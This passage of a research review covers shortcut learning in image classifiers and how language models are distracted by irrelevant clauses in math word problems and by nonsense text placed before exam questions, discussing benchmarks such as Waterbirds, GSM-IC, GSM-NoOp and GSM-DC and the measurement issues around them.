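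In their review, Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts to the loss function, the network's architecture, the training data and the optimization method. For example, the network that used location to tell stars from moons was fully connected. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the picture. Geirhos and colleagues add that collecting more data rarely removes a shortcut, since cows usually stand on grass in the new photos too.

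### Classifiers that have to model the whole picture

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given a picture, so it can stop once it has found any feature that predicts the label. A *generative classifier* learns the probability of the picture given the label, then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable label. If the picture shows a bird, modeling the background isn't enough, because the classifier also has to account for the part that contains the bird.

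Li and colleagues built their classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify a picture, they add noise to it, have the model remove the noise once given the label "waterbird" and once given "landbird", and repeat this with different noise. They then choose the label with the smaller average error.

Generative classifiers raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 32.2% to 79.4%, and ordinary accuracy from 88.8% to 96.8%. The 32.2% is lower than the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues found, probably because Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch, without pretraining on ImageNet. Generative classifiers also did better under changed conditions on the four other datasets. When the task was to recognize blond hair, which few men in the training photos had, worst-group accuracy rose from 50.5% to 69.4%. On tissue slides from a hospital that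 was not in the training data, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 90.8%.

The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence about shortcuts than it looks. Worst-group accuracy rose with ordinary accuracy along the same trend line for both ordinary and generative classifiers, so the generative model may simply have been a better classifier overall. It also had a different architecture from ResNet-50 and about 15 times as many parameters, although larger ResNets did no better.

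The comparison on online comments is cleaner because Li and colleagues used the same architecture and number of parameters for both methods. Compared with the ordinary objective, the generative one raised worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 61.4% but lowered overall accuracy from 91.4% to 79.8%. In simulations, the generative method did worse than the ordinary one when the relevant feature was noisy. With diffusion models, it is also still too slow for practical use.

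### Whether the relevant feature is missing or outweighed

A network that misclassifies a gull in a forest may not have learned what gulls look like, or it may recognize the gull but give the forest more weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) separated these possibilities by testing networks on the same kind of birds against plain gray. When the background matched the bird in the usual 95% of training pictures, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on pictures with backgrounds and 93.7% on gray. When it matched in every training picture, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on birds against gray scored just slightly higher, at 95.5%.

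So these networks could recognize the birds, but the backgrounds had more influence on their answers. The networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have taught them about birds before they were trained on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on simpler pictures, with a handwritten digit in the top half and, for example, a coat or a dress in the bottom half. The label depended on the clothing, but in training the digit always agreed with it. When the digit and the clothing disagreed, the network misclassified every image in the worst group, but a probe could still identify the clothing with high accuracy. The probe was less accurate when the bottom half showed a car or a truck, which are much harder to tell apart than the digits.

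The fading training signal therefore doesn't always prevent a network from learning the relevant feature. The network may learn the feature but give it too little weight, which is easy to fix. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which weighs the features, on a small set of pictures where background and bird were unrelated. Using this method with better architectures and pretraining, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reached 97% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

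### Texture against shape

Researchers have also disagreed about whether convolutional networks lack shape features or have them but give more weight to texture. In 2018 many researchers thought these networks recognized objects by combining edges into parts and parts into shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. One showed a cat with an elephant's skin, and ResNet-50's top prediction was "Indian elephant".

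Geirhos et al. (2019) showed people and four networks 1,280 pictures from 16 categories, each combining the shape of one category with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. They then trained the same architecture on a version of ImageNet in which each photo had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. This network chose the shape 81% of the time, which suggests that the preference for texture depended heavily on the training data.

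These pictures aren't strictly distractor tests, because texture is relevant to what an object is. A cat-shaped object with elephant skin has no correct label, and the researchers told participants so. They had also tested silhouettes and line drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. But the networks had never been trained on such pictures, so they might have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar rather than because texture was missing.

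Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the score doesn't show how often a network recognizes either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%. When they let convolutional networks choose from all of ImageNet's labels, the networks on average named the shape in only 4% of the 2018 pictures, the texture in 21%, and neither in the remaining 75%.

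### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes three further objections to the 2018 test. The borrowed textures carried color and bits of shape. They also covered the background as well as the object, so the texture's category took up more of the picture. People answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have nudged them toward shape.

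The researchers weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, rather than setting cues against each other. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape. A 6-by-6 grid disrupted local shape too. A smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges reduced texture, and converting the picture to grayscale removed color. The table gives accuracy as a share of the accuracy on unaltered pictures. CLIP is a network that learned from images paired with text.

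| | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues found that shuffling small pieces of an image reduced ResNet-50's performance far more than smoothing the texture did. If the network depended mainly on texture, smoothing should have had the largest effect. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance.

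But the interventions weren't equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. It also created artificial edges between the pieces. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two kinds of damage on a common scale. They described each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed features and computed J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

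1 − J(altered) / J(clean).

One study blurred images to reduce texture and smoothly warped them to disrupt shape. When both changes damaged the images equally, all five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape.

The choice of alterations could explain much of the disagreement, and matching the damage may not have reversed the conclusion. In a pilot test without matching, blurring already reduced performance more in four of the five networks. Blurring also removes some shape, and the damage scale depends on the features the researchers chose. Whether these networks rely more on texture or shape remains unsettled.

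### What conflict and removal measure

Setting two cues in conflict measures which one wins. Removing a cue measures whether the network needs it. The answers can differ even for a very simple network. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a Waterbirds picture is roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Suppose the bird adds 2 points toward the correct label and the background adds 3 points toward whichever label it suggests:

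- On an ordinary picture, where the two agree, the total is 5 and the network is right.
- When they conflict, the total is 2 − 3 = −1 and the network is wrong.
- With the background removed from an ordinary picture, the total is 2 and the network is right.
- With the bird removed instead, the total is 3 and the network still gives the original label.

The conflict test would suggest that the network classifies by background, while the removal tests would suggest that it can do without either cue as long as the other is present. Both sets of results are correct, but neither fully describes the network.

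Most distractor tests resemble the conflict test because they leave the relevant information in place and add something that competes with it. When a distractor changes an answer, it may have outweighed a relevant feature that the model would otherwise have used correctly. For example, BiDAF Ensemble correctly answered "John Elway" before the sentence about Jeff Dean was added.

### When the label causes the picture

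Background and texture tests both require altered pictures. Veitch and colleagues asked whether ordinary data can reveal violations of counterfactual invariance (the requirement that predictions stay the same when only an irrelevant factor changes). They proved that an invariant model's predictions show a statistical pattern, which depends on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label.

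In Waterbirds the label comes first, because the type of bird and the background together determine the picture. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, use this causal structure for objects and backgrounds. Let X be the picture, Y the type of bird, Z the background and f the classifier. An invariant classifier then satisfies

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y,

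which means that its predictions are independent of the background *among birds of the same type*. It should call waterbirds "waterbird" equally often on land and on water, and likewise for landbirds.

Requiring predictions to be independent of the background overall would be a mistake. A perfect classifier would answer "waterbird" for 85% of the training pictures with water and 1.6% of those with land, because those are the actual shares of waterbirds. To equalize the two rates, a classifier would have to misclassify at least 1,037 of the 4,795 pictures, more than a fifth.

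Now suppose that the features cause the label. Researchers paste birds onto backgrounds at random, and visitors to two websites vote on whether each picture is attractive. The pictures with water happen to go to the website with more generous voters. Here the picture causes the label, and the choice of website creates a spurious correlation between water and approval. An invariant model has no reason to favor water, so its predictions should be independent of the background overall:

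f(X) ⊥ Z.

They need not be independent among pictures with the same label. The generous voters will have approved some duller birds, so among the approved pictures, an invariant model would tend to score those with water lower. (If the correlation instead came from selecting which pictures to include, the first signature could apply even though the picture causes the label.)

The difference matters because developers can add a penalty during training that pushes a model toward one signature or the other. Veitch and colleagues tried both penalties on product reviews. In one task, the model predicted whether a product was clothing. The product's category influences what reviewers write, so the label causes the text. They swapped positive and negative adjectives, which should not affect the category. The penalty with the matching signature made the model less sensitive to the swaps, while the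 mismatched penalty made it more sensitive than no penalty.

Makar and colleagues first reweight the training data so that label and background become unrelated. On Waterbirds, their formula would give each waterbird on land a weight of about 14.7 and each landbird on land a weight of 0.78. After this reweighting, a classifier that ignores the background satisfies both signatures.

Equal accuracy across backgrounds doesn't prove that a classifier is invariant to them, because accuracy is averaged over groups of pictures. A classifier could recognize gulls only on water and mallards only on land. If gulls and mallards were equally common on each background, its accuracy on waterbirds would be the same on both. Testing it with the same bird on both backgrounds would reveal that its answers depend on the background.

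## Irrelevant clauses in school mathematics problems

Solving a school arithmetic problem usually requires every number in the text, a regularity much like the matching backgrounds in Waterbirds. A model trained on such problems could learn to use every number, which would work until someone added an irrelevant one. But a careful person might also use the extra number, assuming the author included it for a reason. The main dispute about these tests is whether the models' mistakes come from a learned habit of using every number or from this assumption about the author.

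Most of the tests start from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 grade-school problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

### One added sentence

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* was the first large test. The models it used, OpenAI's Codex and GPT-3.5 from 2022, are now outdated, but it varied its distractors more systematically than most later tests. It added one sentence to each of 100 fairly easy GSM8K problems, just before the question. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets, so she needs 8 more. The added sentence might say that her neighbor rides 8 kilometers to the bus station every day.

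The researchers varied three properties of the sentence separately:

- its topic, which could be close to the problem's or unrelated, such as somebody's shoe size
- the person in it, who could be connected to a character in the problem ("Jeanne's neighbor") or new ("Ada")
- its number, which could be within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution, or far outside that range

The resulting dataset, GSM-IC, contains 58,052 variants. The researchers checked by hand that the added sentences left the answers unchanged, and tested the models on a sample of 4,000 variants, about 40 per problem.

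The table gives Codex's accuracy (%) with three prompts. One showed it a problem solved step by step, another had it split the problem into subproblems first, and the last had it write a Python program.

| | Step by step | Subproblems | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 95.0 | 94.0 | 83.0 |
| Unrelated topic | 80.7 | 83.4 | 63.5 |
| Related topic | 63.1 | 70.8 | 44.1 |
| New person | 76.6 | 78.2 | 58.4 |
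| Person connected to the problem | 68.3 | 77.0 | 50.7 |
| Number far out of range | 74.6 | 77.8 | 54.5 |
| Number in range | 70.2 | 77.2 | 54.3 |

The topic of the irrelevant clause mattered most. Connecting the clause to one of the characters lowered scores by about 8 points with two of the prompts and 1 point with the other. The size of the number in the clause made little difference, at most 4 points.

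Sentences on unrelated topics come closest to a neutral insertion, and they did nearly half as much damage as sentences on related topics. So a good part of the loss probably came from adding any sentence at all. (These sentences usually contained a number too, so they weren't entirely neutral.)

With the best of the basic prompts, Codex solved every sampled distractor variant for only 18 of the 100 problems, and with the step-by-step prompt it did so for only 6. This measure is strict, because a model that got each variant right 97% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 40 variants right for only about 30% of problems.

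These errors are hard to defend as a reasonable reading of the question. In another problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so she spends $48 a year. The added sentence was about her neighbor, who buys shampoo and moisturizer every ten months. With one prompt, the model applied the ten months to Maria's soap and arrived at $960. With another, it did not use the ten months but still gave a wrong answer, $96.

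Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy with the step-by-step prompt from 72.4% to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the distractors. Replacing the solved example with one whose solution ignored an irrelevant remark about peaches raised accuracy to 76.8%. Taking a majority vote over 20 sampled solutions raised it to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 solutions was right for 99.7% of the variants, so the distractors made a right solution less likely but rarely prevented the model from producing one.

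### The kiwi problem

A neighbor's bus ride is easy to dismiss. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, wrote clauses that look as if they belong in the calculation. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. For a dataset called GSM-NoOp they also added a clause with no bearing on the answer. (A "no-op" is a computer instruction that does nothing.)

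In one well-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question is how many kiwis he has.

1. On Sunday he picks 2 × 44 = 88 kiwis.
2. Small kiwis are still kiwis, so all 88 count.
3. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190.

OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis from Sunday's 88 and answered 185.

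All the models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested did worse on GSM-NoOp. They also tested versions of the problems with one or two extra clauses that do affect the answer, such as a further price change in a problem about phone charges. These versions can serve as a rough control for the length of the problem. The table gives accuracy (%) for some of the models:

| | Nothing added | One relevant clause | Two relevant clauses | Irrelevant clause |
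|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

GPT-4o lost 1 point when a relevant clause was added to the problem and 32 points when an irrelevant one was added. The extra text is probably not the main cause of the larger drop, since relevant clauses also add text and usually require more arithmetic. This argument is much weaker for the small Phi-3-mini, because almost any added clause hurt it badly.

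Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models turn statements into operations without understanding them. In their account, the models use what this report calls a shortcut, matching a problem to similar ones from training and copying the steps. A model would subtract when a problem mentions smaller fruit because such mentions led to subtraction in the training problems, and it would multiply when a problem mentions a discount, whatever the context.

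### What the statistical criticisms cover

*GSM-Symbolic* also claimed that most models do worse when only the names and numbers in a problem change. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data, and took the decline as further evidence of pattern matching. Most of the statistical criticism concerns this decline, not the effect of irrelevant clauses.

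Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) reanalyzed the published scores and found that only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the changed problems, while one did significantly better. They also found that a quantity that was 62 in one original problem ranged from 100 to 500 in the new versions, and larger numbers make arithmetic errors more likely. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in that problem right 86.6% of the time with smaller numbers and 82.1% of the time with the published ones. That 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points the model lost across the benchmark, but one template isn't enough to tell how much of that loss was due to arithmetic.

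In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 open models and analysed the results with a regression that gives each template its own level of difficulty, since 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent problems. Only eight models showed a significant change. The numbers in the new versions were also larger overall than in the originals, and after they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of those models.

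Długosz and colleagues explicitly exclude irrelevant clauses from their study. Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp, which includes such clauses, than on the original problems. Larger numbers can't explain the table above either, since every column uses problems with new numbers. The claim about names and numbers therefore looks weak for many of the models, but the drop on GSM-NoOp is far too large to be noise.

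### Would a sensible reader subtract the kiwis?

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect each other's remarks to be relevant, which he called the maxim of relation. A reader who expects the kiwi problem to follow this maxim will wonder why it mentions five small kiwis, and may decide that Oliver isn't supposed to count them. The students in Schwarz and colleagues' study reasoned similarly when they gave more weight to a description they believed a psychologist had written. The prompt strengthens this expectation because it includes eight solved GSM8K problems before each question, and GSM8K problems seldom contain a number the solver doesn't need.

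The maxim gives a reader reason to think that a clause matters, but not how to use it, so how well the maxim excuses a wrong answer depends on the clause, as two more examples from GSM-NoOp show.

In one problem, a customer buys 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The answer is $90 − $30 = $60. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. That is wrong, but the donation appears in the question as a condition, so a reader could reasonably think the writer meant it to affect the answer.

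In the other problem, Liam buys school supplies that now cost $291 in total. The question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The model o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. The word "assuming" suggests that the inflation figure matters, but last year's prices don't change what Liam owes now. A reader puzzled by the clause could have answered $291 and mentioned the doubt.

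The kiwi problem falls in between. Someone might leave fruit that was too small to sell out of the count, but "a bit smaller than average" hardly suggests the kiwis were too small to sell, and the question asks how many Oliver *has*.

A re-run in March 2026 was meant to measure how much of the drop comes from ambiguous clauses. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released GSM-NoOp, so the re-run used a new version. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 problems, using the three published examples as a guide, and 945 of the results were usable. On these, GPT-4o lost almost exactly as much accuracy as in the original test.

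GPT-5.5 then labeled each of the 945 clauses as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and judged only 117 to be irrelevant. One of the 117 described a bulk discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller order. In one of the rejected clauses, officials reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers, not three-pointers. That could well change his total, in which case a model that took the clause into account would be right and the answer key would be wrong.

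In the re-run, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 percentage points on the 117 remaining problems, and none of the losses was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the models had made a reasonable judgment about clauses that might have mattered.

A language model can easily write a bad distractor. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, give an example from GPT-3.5. Betty is saving for a $100 wallet. She has $50, and her parents and grandparents give her $15 and $30, so she needs $5 more. GPT-3.5 added the supposedly irrelevant detail that her grandparents later gave her another $2, which changes the answer to $3.

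### How much the audit settles

The re-run used only 117 problems, so it could easily miss a real loss of 2 or 3 points, though it would detect a loss of 32 points. For a model that gets about 95% of the problems right, the margin of error is roughly 4 points either way, and larger after accounting for problems that share a template.

The auditors also disagreed. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses, while Claude Opus 4.6, which audited them as well, kept 36%. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is close to the maximum, because two auditors who keep such different shares can't reach a kappa much above 0.4. If the figure refers to the decision to keep or reject a clause, Opus must have kept about 100 of the 117 clauses that GPT-5.5 kept, so the two differed mostly in how strict they were. The drop was indistinguishable from zero with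 either selection, so the choice of auditor doesn't affect the main result, though it does affect the share of ambiguous clauses.

A more serious problem is that both auditors were language models. If GPT-5.5 tended to call a clause ambiguous whenever the clause led it to a wrong answer, the audit would have removed the most distracting clauses along with the truly ambiguous ones. The remaining clauses would then produce no drop because they don't distract language models. The bulk discount gives some reason to suspect this. Unlike the kiwi clause, it states when it applies, so a solver can check the condition and move on.

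Human judges who hadn't seen the models' answers could help separate ambiguity from distraction. The problem would be at fault if most people also answered 185, and the models would be at fault if people nearly always answered 190 and the models didn't. The re-run had no human judges, and nobody can check the original clauses for ambiguity while they remain unpublished. The similar drop on the 945 new problems suggests that the two datasets are alike, but datasets with different shares of ambiguous clauses can produce the same drop.

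The re-run shows that a test of this kind can produce a drop of about 30 points even if most of its distractors fail the first requirement, which is to keep the correct answer the same. It also shows that these three models can ignore an extra number when it is clearly irrelevant. It provides weaker evidence that the original errors were reasonable.

### Worked examples that ignore the clause

If a model merely misjudges what the question's author wants, a few solved examples should correct the mistake. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried providing such examples in two ways, and neither helped much.

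In one experiment, the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem, with different numbers and without the irrelevant clause, so the model could copy the calculation and change the numbers. Accuracy stayed within the normal spread for the main models reported, although some weaker models improved a good deal. This result is poor evidence against the possibility that the models reasonably took the clause to be relevant, because someone who has seen eight versions of the kiwi problem without small kiwis, and then one with them, has more reason to think that the small kiwis make a difference.

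The other experiment is a better test because its eight examples came from different GSM-NoOp problems, and each solution ignored the irrelevant clause. If the errors came only from uncertainty about the convention, these examples should have reduced them. But Llama-3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

However, Mirzadeh and colleagues describe results for only these two small models, not for GPT-4o or the o1 models. Small models may also be bad at learning any rule from examples. Ivanova and colleagues say that the failure to benefit from examples might even suggest that models struggle to match patterns within a prompt. They propose telling the models that some of the information might be irrelevant.

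GSM-IC had already tried both remedies on older models, and both helped somewhat. The results may differ because the two datasets add different kinds of clauses. The GSM-IC example about peaches teaches a model to skip a sentence about something else, which is all it needs to do with sentences about bus rides and shoe sizes. The clauses in GSM-NoOp describe the things the model has to count or price, so it has to work out why each clause makes no difference. Eight examples about other objects might not teach it to do that.

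### How old is the captain?

People make these mistakes too. *Word problems* (Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues, 2015), a review of research on arithmetic word problems, reports that irrelevant content, numerical or verbal, leads to more errors. It also describes a study in which 97 first and second graders heard about a ship carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats. When asked how old the captain was, 76 of the children used the numbers to work out an age.

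According to Daroczy and colleagues, children get unusual problems wrong partly because of beliefs they pick up in the classroom. Textbooks generally imply that every problem has a solution and that every number matters. Memory may also play a part. According to *Inhibitory control and academic achievement*, poor problem solvers tend to remember more of the information they were supposed to suppress and less of the information they needed.

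But an irrelevant number doesn't always make a problem harder. For *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems* (Hickendorff, 2021), 444 Dutch pupils in grades three to six solved problems with and without one. In one problem, they had to work out how many contestants finish a cycling race if 684 "from 10 different countries" start and 248 drop out. Pupils in every grade did equally well with and without the irrelevant number, although Hickendorff had expected it to make the problems harder, especially for younger pupils.

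The detail about "10 different countries" is closer to a GSM-IC distractor than to the detail about small kiwis, because it doesn't suggest an arithmetic operation. The Dutch results therefore don't show that children would get the kiwi problem right, but they make the old Codex results look worse, since Codex's accuracy fell even when the distractor was a remark about shoe sizes.

The children who answered the captain problem also show why it is hard to separate a shortcut from a reasonable reading. Children learn to use every number in a problem because their textbook problems usually require it. The rule is also a sensible guess about what a teacher wants, as long as the teacher sets textbook problems. It becomes a mistake when someone keeps following it where it no longer makes sense, as when a child adds sheep to goats to find the captain's age.

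### Distractors that cannot affect the answer

Generating the whole problem from a diagram is one way to avoid the dispute over ambiguous clauses. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a benchmark called GSM-DC. Each point in the diagram is a quantity, and an arrow from one quantity to another means that the solver needs the first to compute the second. A program identifies the quantities that lead to the answer, adds others that do not, and turns them all into sentences.

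In a simple problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, and the Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets. The question is how many Zion Markets the Science Park has, and the answer is 4. The distractor is that the Engineering Campus has as many Zion Markets as T&T Supermarkets. This doesn't affect the Science Park under any reading of the text, so nobody needs to judge whether it is relevant.

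The researchers gave six models problems with 1 to 15 distractors. On five-step problems, going from 1 distractor to 15 lowered GPT-4.1's score from 26% to 2% and Grok-3-Beta's from 43% to 19%. These scores are for the written solution, in which every step has to be correct, and they aren't comparable with the accuracies on GSM-IC or GSM-NoOp. The accuracy of the models' final answers fell less. The researchers also used a measure that fails any solution containing an unnecessary quantity, even if the final answer is right, so some of the failures may be harmless extra steps.

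GSM-DC removes the ambiguity but doesn't control for length. Fifteen distractors make a short problem very long, and GSM-DC doesn't test the effect of adding 15 neutral sentences without quantities instead. A general effect of added text could explain some of the decline.

The most informative part of the study is a training experiment. Yang, Huang and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 30,000 problems each. For one copy the problems had no distractors, and for others they had few or many. The table gives the share of fully correct solutions (%) on new problems of up to 15 steps:

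| Distractors in training | Test problems without distractors | Test problems with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 |
| Few | 67.3 | 64.8 |
| Many | 82.3 | 78.0 |

The model trained only on problems in which every quantity was relevant lost 46 points when tested on problems with irrelevant quantities. The model trained with many distractors lost 4 points and did just as well on clean problems. This difference is strong evidence that the first model had learned a shortcut.

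Unfamiliarity could also explain the result, because the first model had never seen irrelevant sentences, and problems with many distractors are longer. Length alone is an unlikely cause, because including even a few distractors in training reduced the loss to 2.5 points. It is unclear why the model trained on a few distractors did worse on clean problems. Training on distractors also didn't teach a fully general skill. The model trained on many distractors solved only 18.6% of problems that contained distractors and took 16 to 22 steps, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on none.

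This experiment shows that a model can learn from its training data to use every quantity in a problem. GPT-4o may not have learned to subtract the small kiwis that way, because commercial models also train on a lot of ordinary text in which most numbers are irrelevant to the question.

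## Meaningless text placed before a question

Zhang and colleagues put thousands of made-up words, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", in front of exam questions. Unlike a stray number or a medical term, these words give a model nothing to misuse. Average scores mostly stayed about the same, but the models did much worse on some questions and much better on others.

A program built these pseudo-words from three to eight random letters and discarded any used in English. The researchers joined the words into ten passages of 10,000 tokens each and sent one passage as a separate message before the question. They used 190 questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and 500 each from MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exams in many subjects), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each model answered every question twice with each passage and 20 times with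 nothing added. The eight models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest level, and the effect is smaller when they reason more.

### Measuring changes that cancel out

For question i, let sᵢ₀ be the model's chance of answering correctly with nothing added, and sᵢⱼ its chance with passage j in front. The change for that question is

Δᵢ = (sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … + sᵢ₁₀) / 10 − sᵢ₀.

*Instability* is the average size of these changes over all N questions, ignoring their signs:

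(|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N.

*Worst-tail degradation* is the average loss among the 10% of questions that lost the most. Here is an invented benchmark of ten questions:

| Question | Accuracy with nothing added | Accuracy with added text | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | −30 |
| 2 | 90% | 80% | −10 |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 4 | 55% | 85% | +30 |
| 5 to 10 | same in both conditions | same in both conditions | 0 |

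The changes add up to zero, so the overall score doesn't change. But instability is (30 + 10 + 10 + 30) / 10 = 8 points. The worst tenth of the benchmark is question 1, so worst-tail degradation is 30 points.

Instability can miss some flips because Δᵢ averages over the ten passages first, so a passage that helps with a question can cancel out another that hurts.

### How much of the change is noise

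Both measures would be above zero even if the added text did nothing. If a model gets a question right half the time, two batches of 20 answers to the same prompt will differ in accuracy by about 12.5 points on average. Worst-tail degradation has a further problem because it selects the questions with the largest losses, and some of those had an unlucky second batch.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the noise floor for both measures by running 1,000 of the mock comparisons described earlier, which use only answers to the unaltered questions. They drew the answers at random with replacement (bootstrapping), then subtracted the average mock result for each measure from the real one.

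Correcting for noise removes more than half of GPT-5.5's apparent loss on GPQA. The observed worst-tail degradation was 28.9 points, but 16.8 points would have appeared with no added text. For Mistral Large 3, this noise floor was 12.1 of the 65.3 points observed.

Simple subtraction probably removes too much, because noise adds less to a large real change than to a change of zero. To check this, the researchers picked the worst questions using half of the answers and measured the loss on the other half. This loss was higher than the one from subtraction in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. For Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, it was 61.7 points, compared with 53.2 from subtraction.

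### Stable scores, unstable answers

The table gives results for five of the models on GPQA, with instability and worst-tail degradation after subtracting noise:

| | Accuracy with nothing added (%) | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Worst-tail degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.0 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
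| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, and its instability and worst-tail degradation were highest on GPQA. The worst tenth of GPQA is only 19 questions. For Mistral Large 3, a 53-point loss on those 19 would lower the overall score by about 5 points, but gains on other questions offset part of that loss.

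Gains and losses don't always cancel. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved by 8.5 points on GPQA, and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA.

Some of the answers that changed were to basic questions. When GPT-5.4 had to compute 22 / 2 + 9 with nothing added, it first named the option "19", then did the sum and corrected itself to 20. With pseudo-words in front, it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and kept the wrong option. Another question asked which of several vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry. The model correctly picked E with the pseudo-words, but without them it picked Z, which isn't a vowel.

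The researchers had GPT-5.5 classify the errors on questions where GPT-5.4's accuracy changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 62% of the errors that appeared with the added text were calculation mistakes. On SimpleQA, 96% were false factual claims.

### Which questions change

The affected questions differ from model to model. Zhang and colleagues correlated the per-question changes of every pair of models, on a scale where 1 means two models gain and lose on the same questions and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation on MMLU-Pro was 0.00. Two models shared about 8 of the 50 questions on which each lost the most, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

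Noise in the measured changes is unlikely to explain the correlation of zero between models. When the researchers randomly split each model's answers in half and computed the changes separately in each half, the two sets of changes had an average correlation of 0.73. With measurements this reliable, a true correlation of 0.30 between models would have shown up as at least 0.22.

Even closely related models can differ. In a separate test on an older benchmark, the changes in the base version of Gemma 4 12B were almost uncorrelated with those in the chat-trained version (a correlation of 0.01).

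Ambiguous questions don't explain these flips, though they may explain much of the damage from irrelevant clauses in school mathematics. Three language models flagged questions that were ambiguous or lacked necessary information, and the number of flags was unrelated to the size or direction of GPT-5.4's changes.

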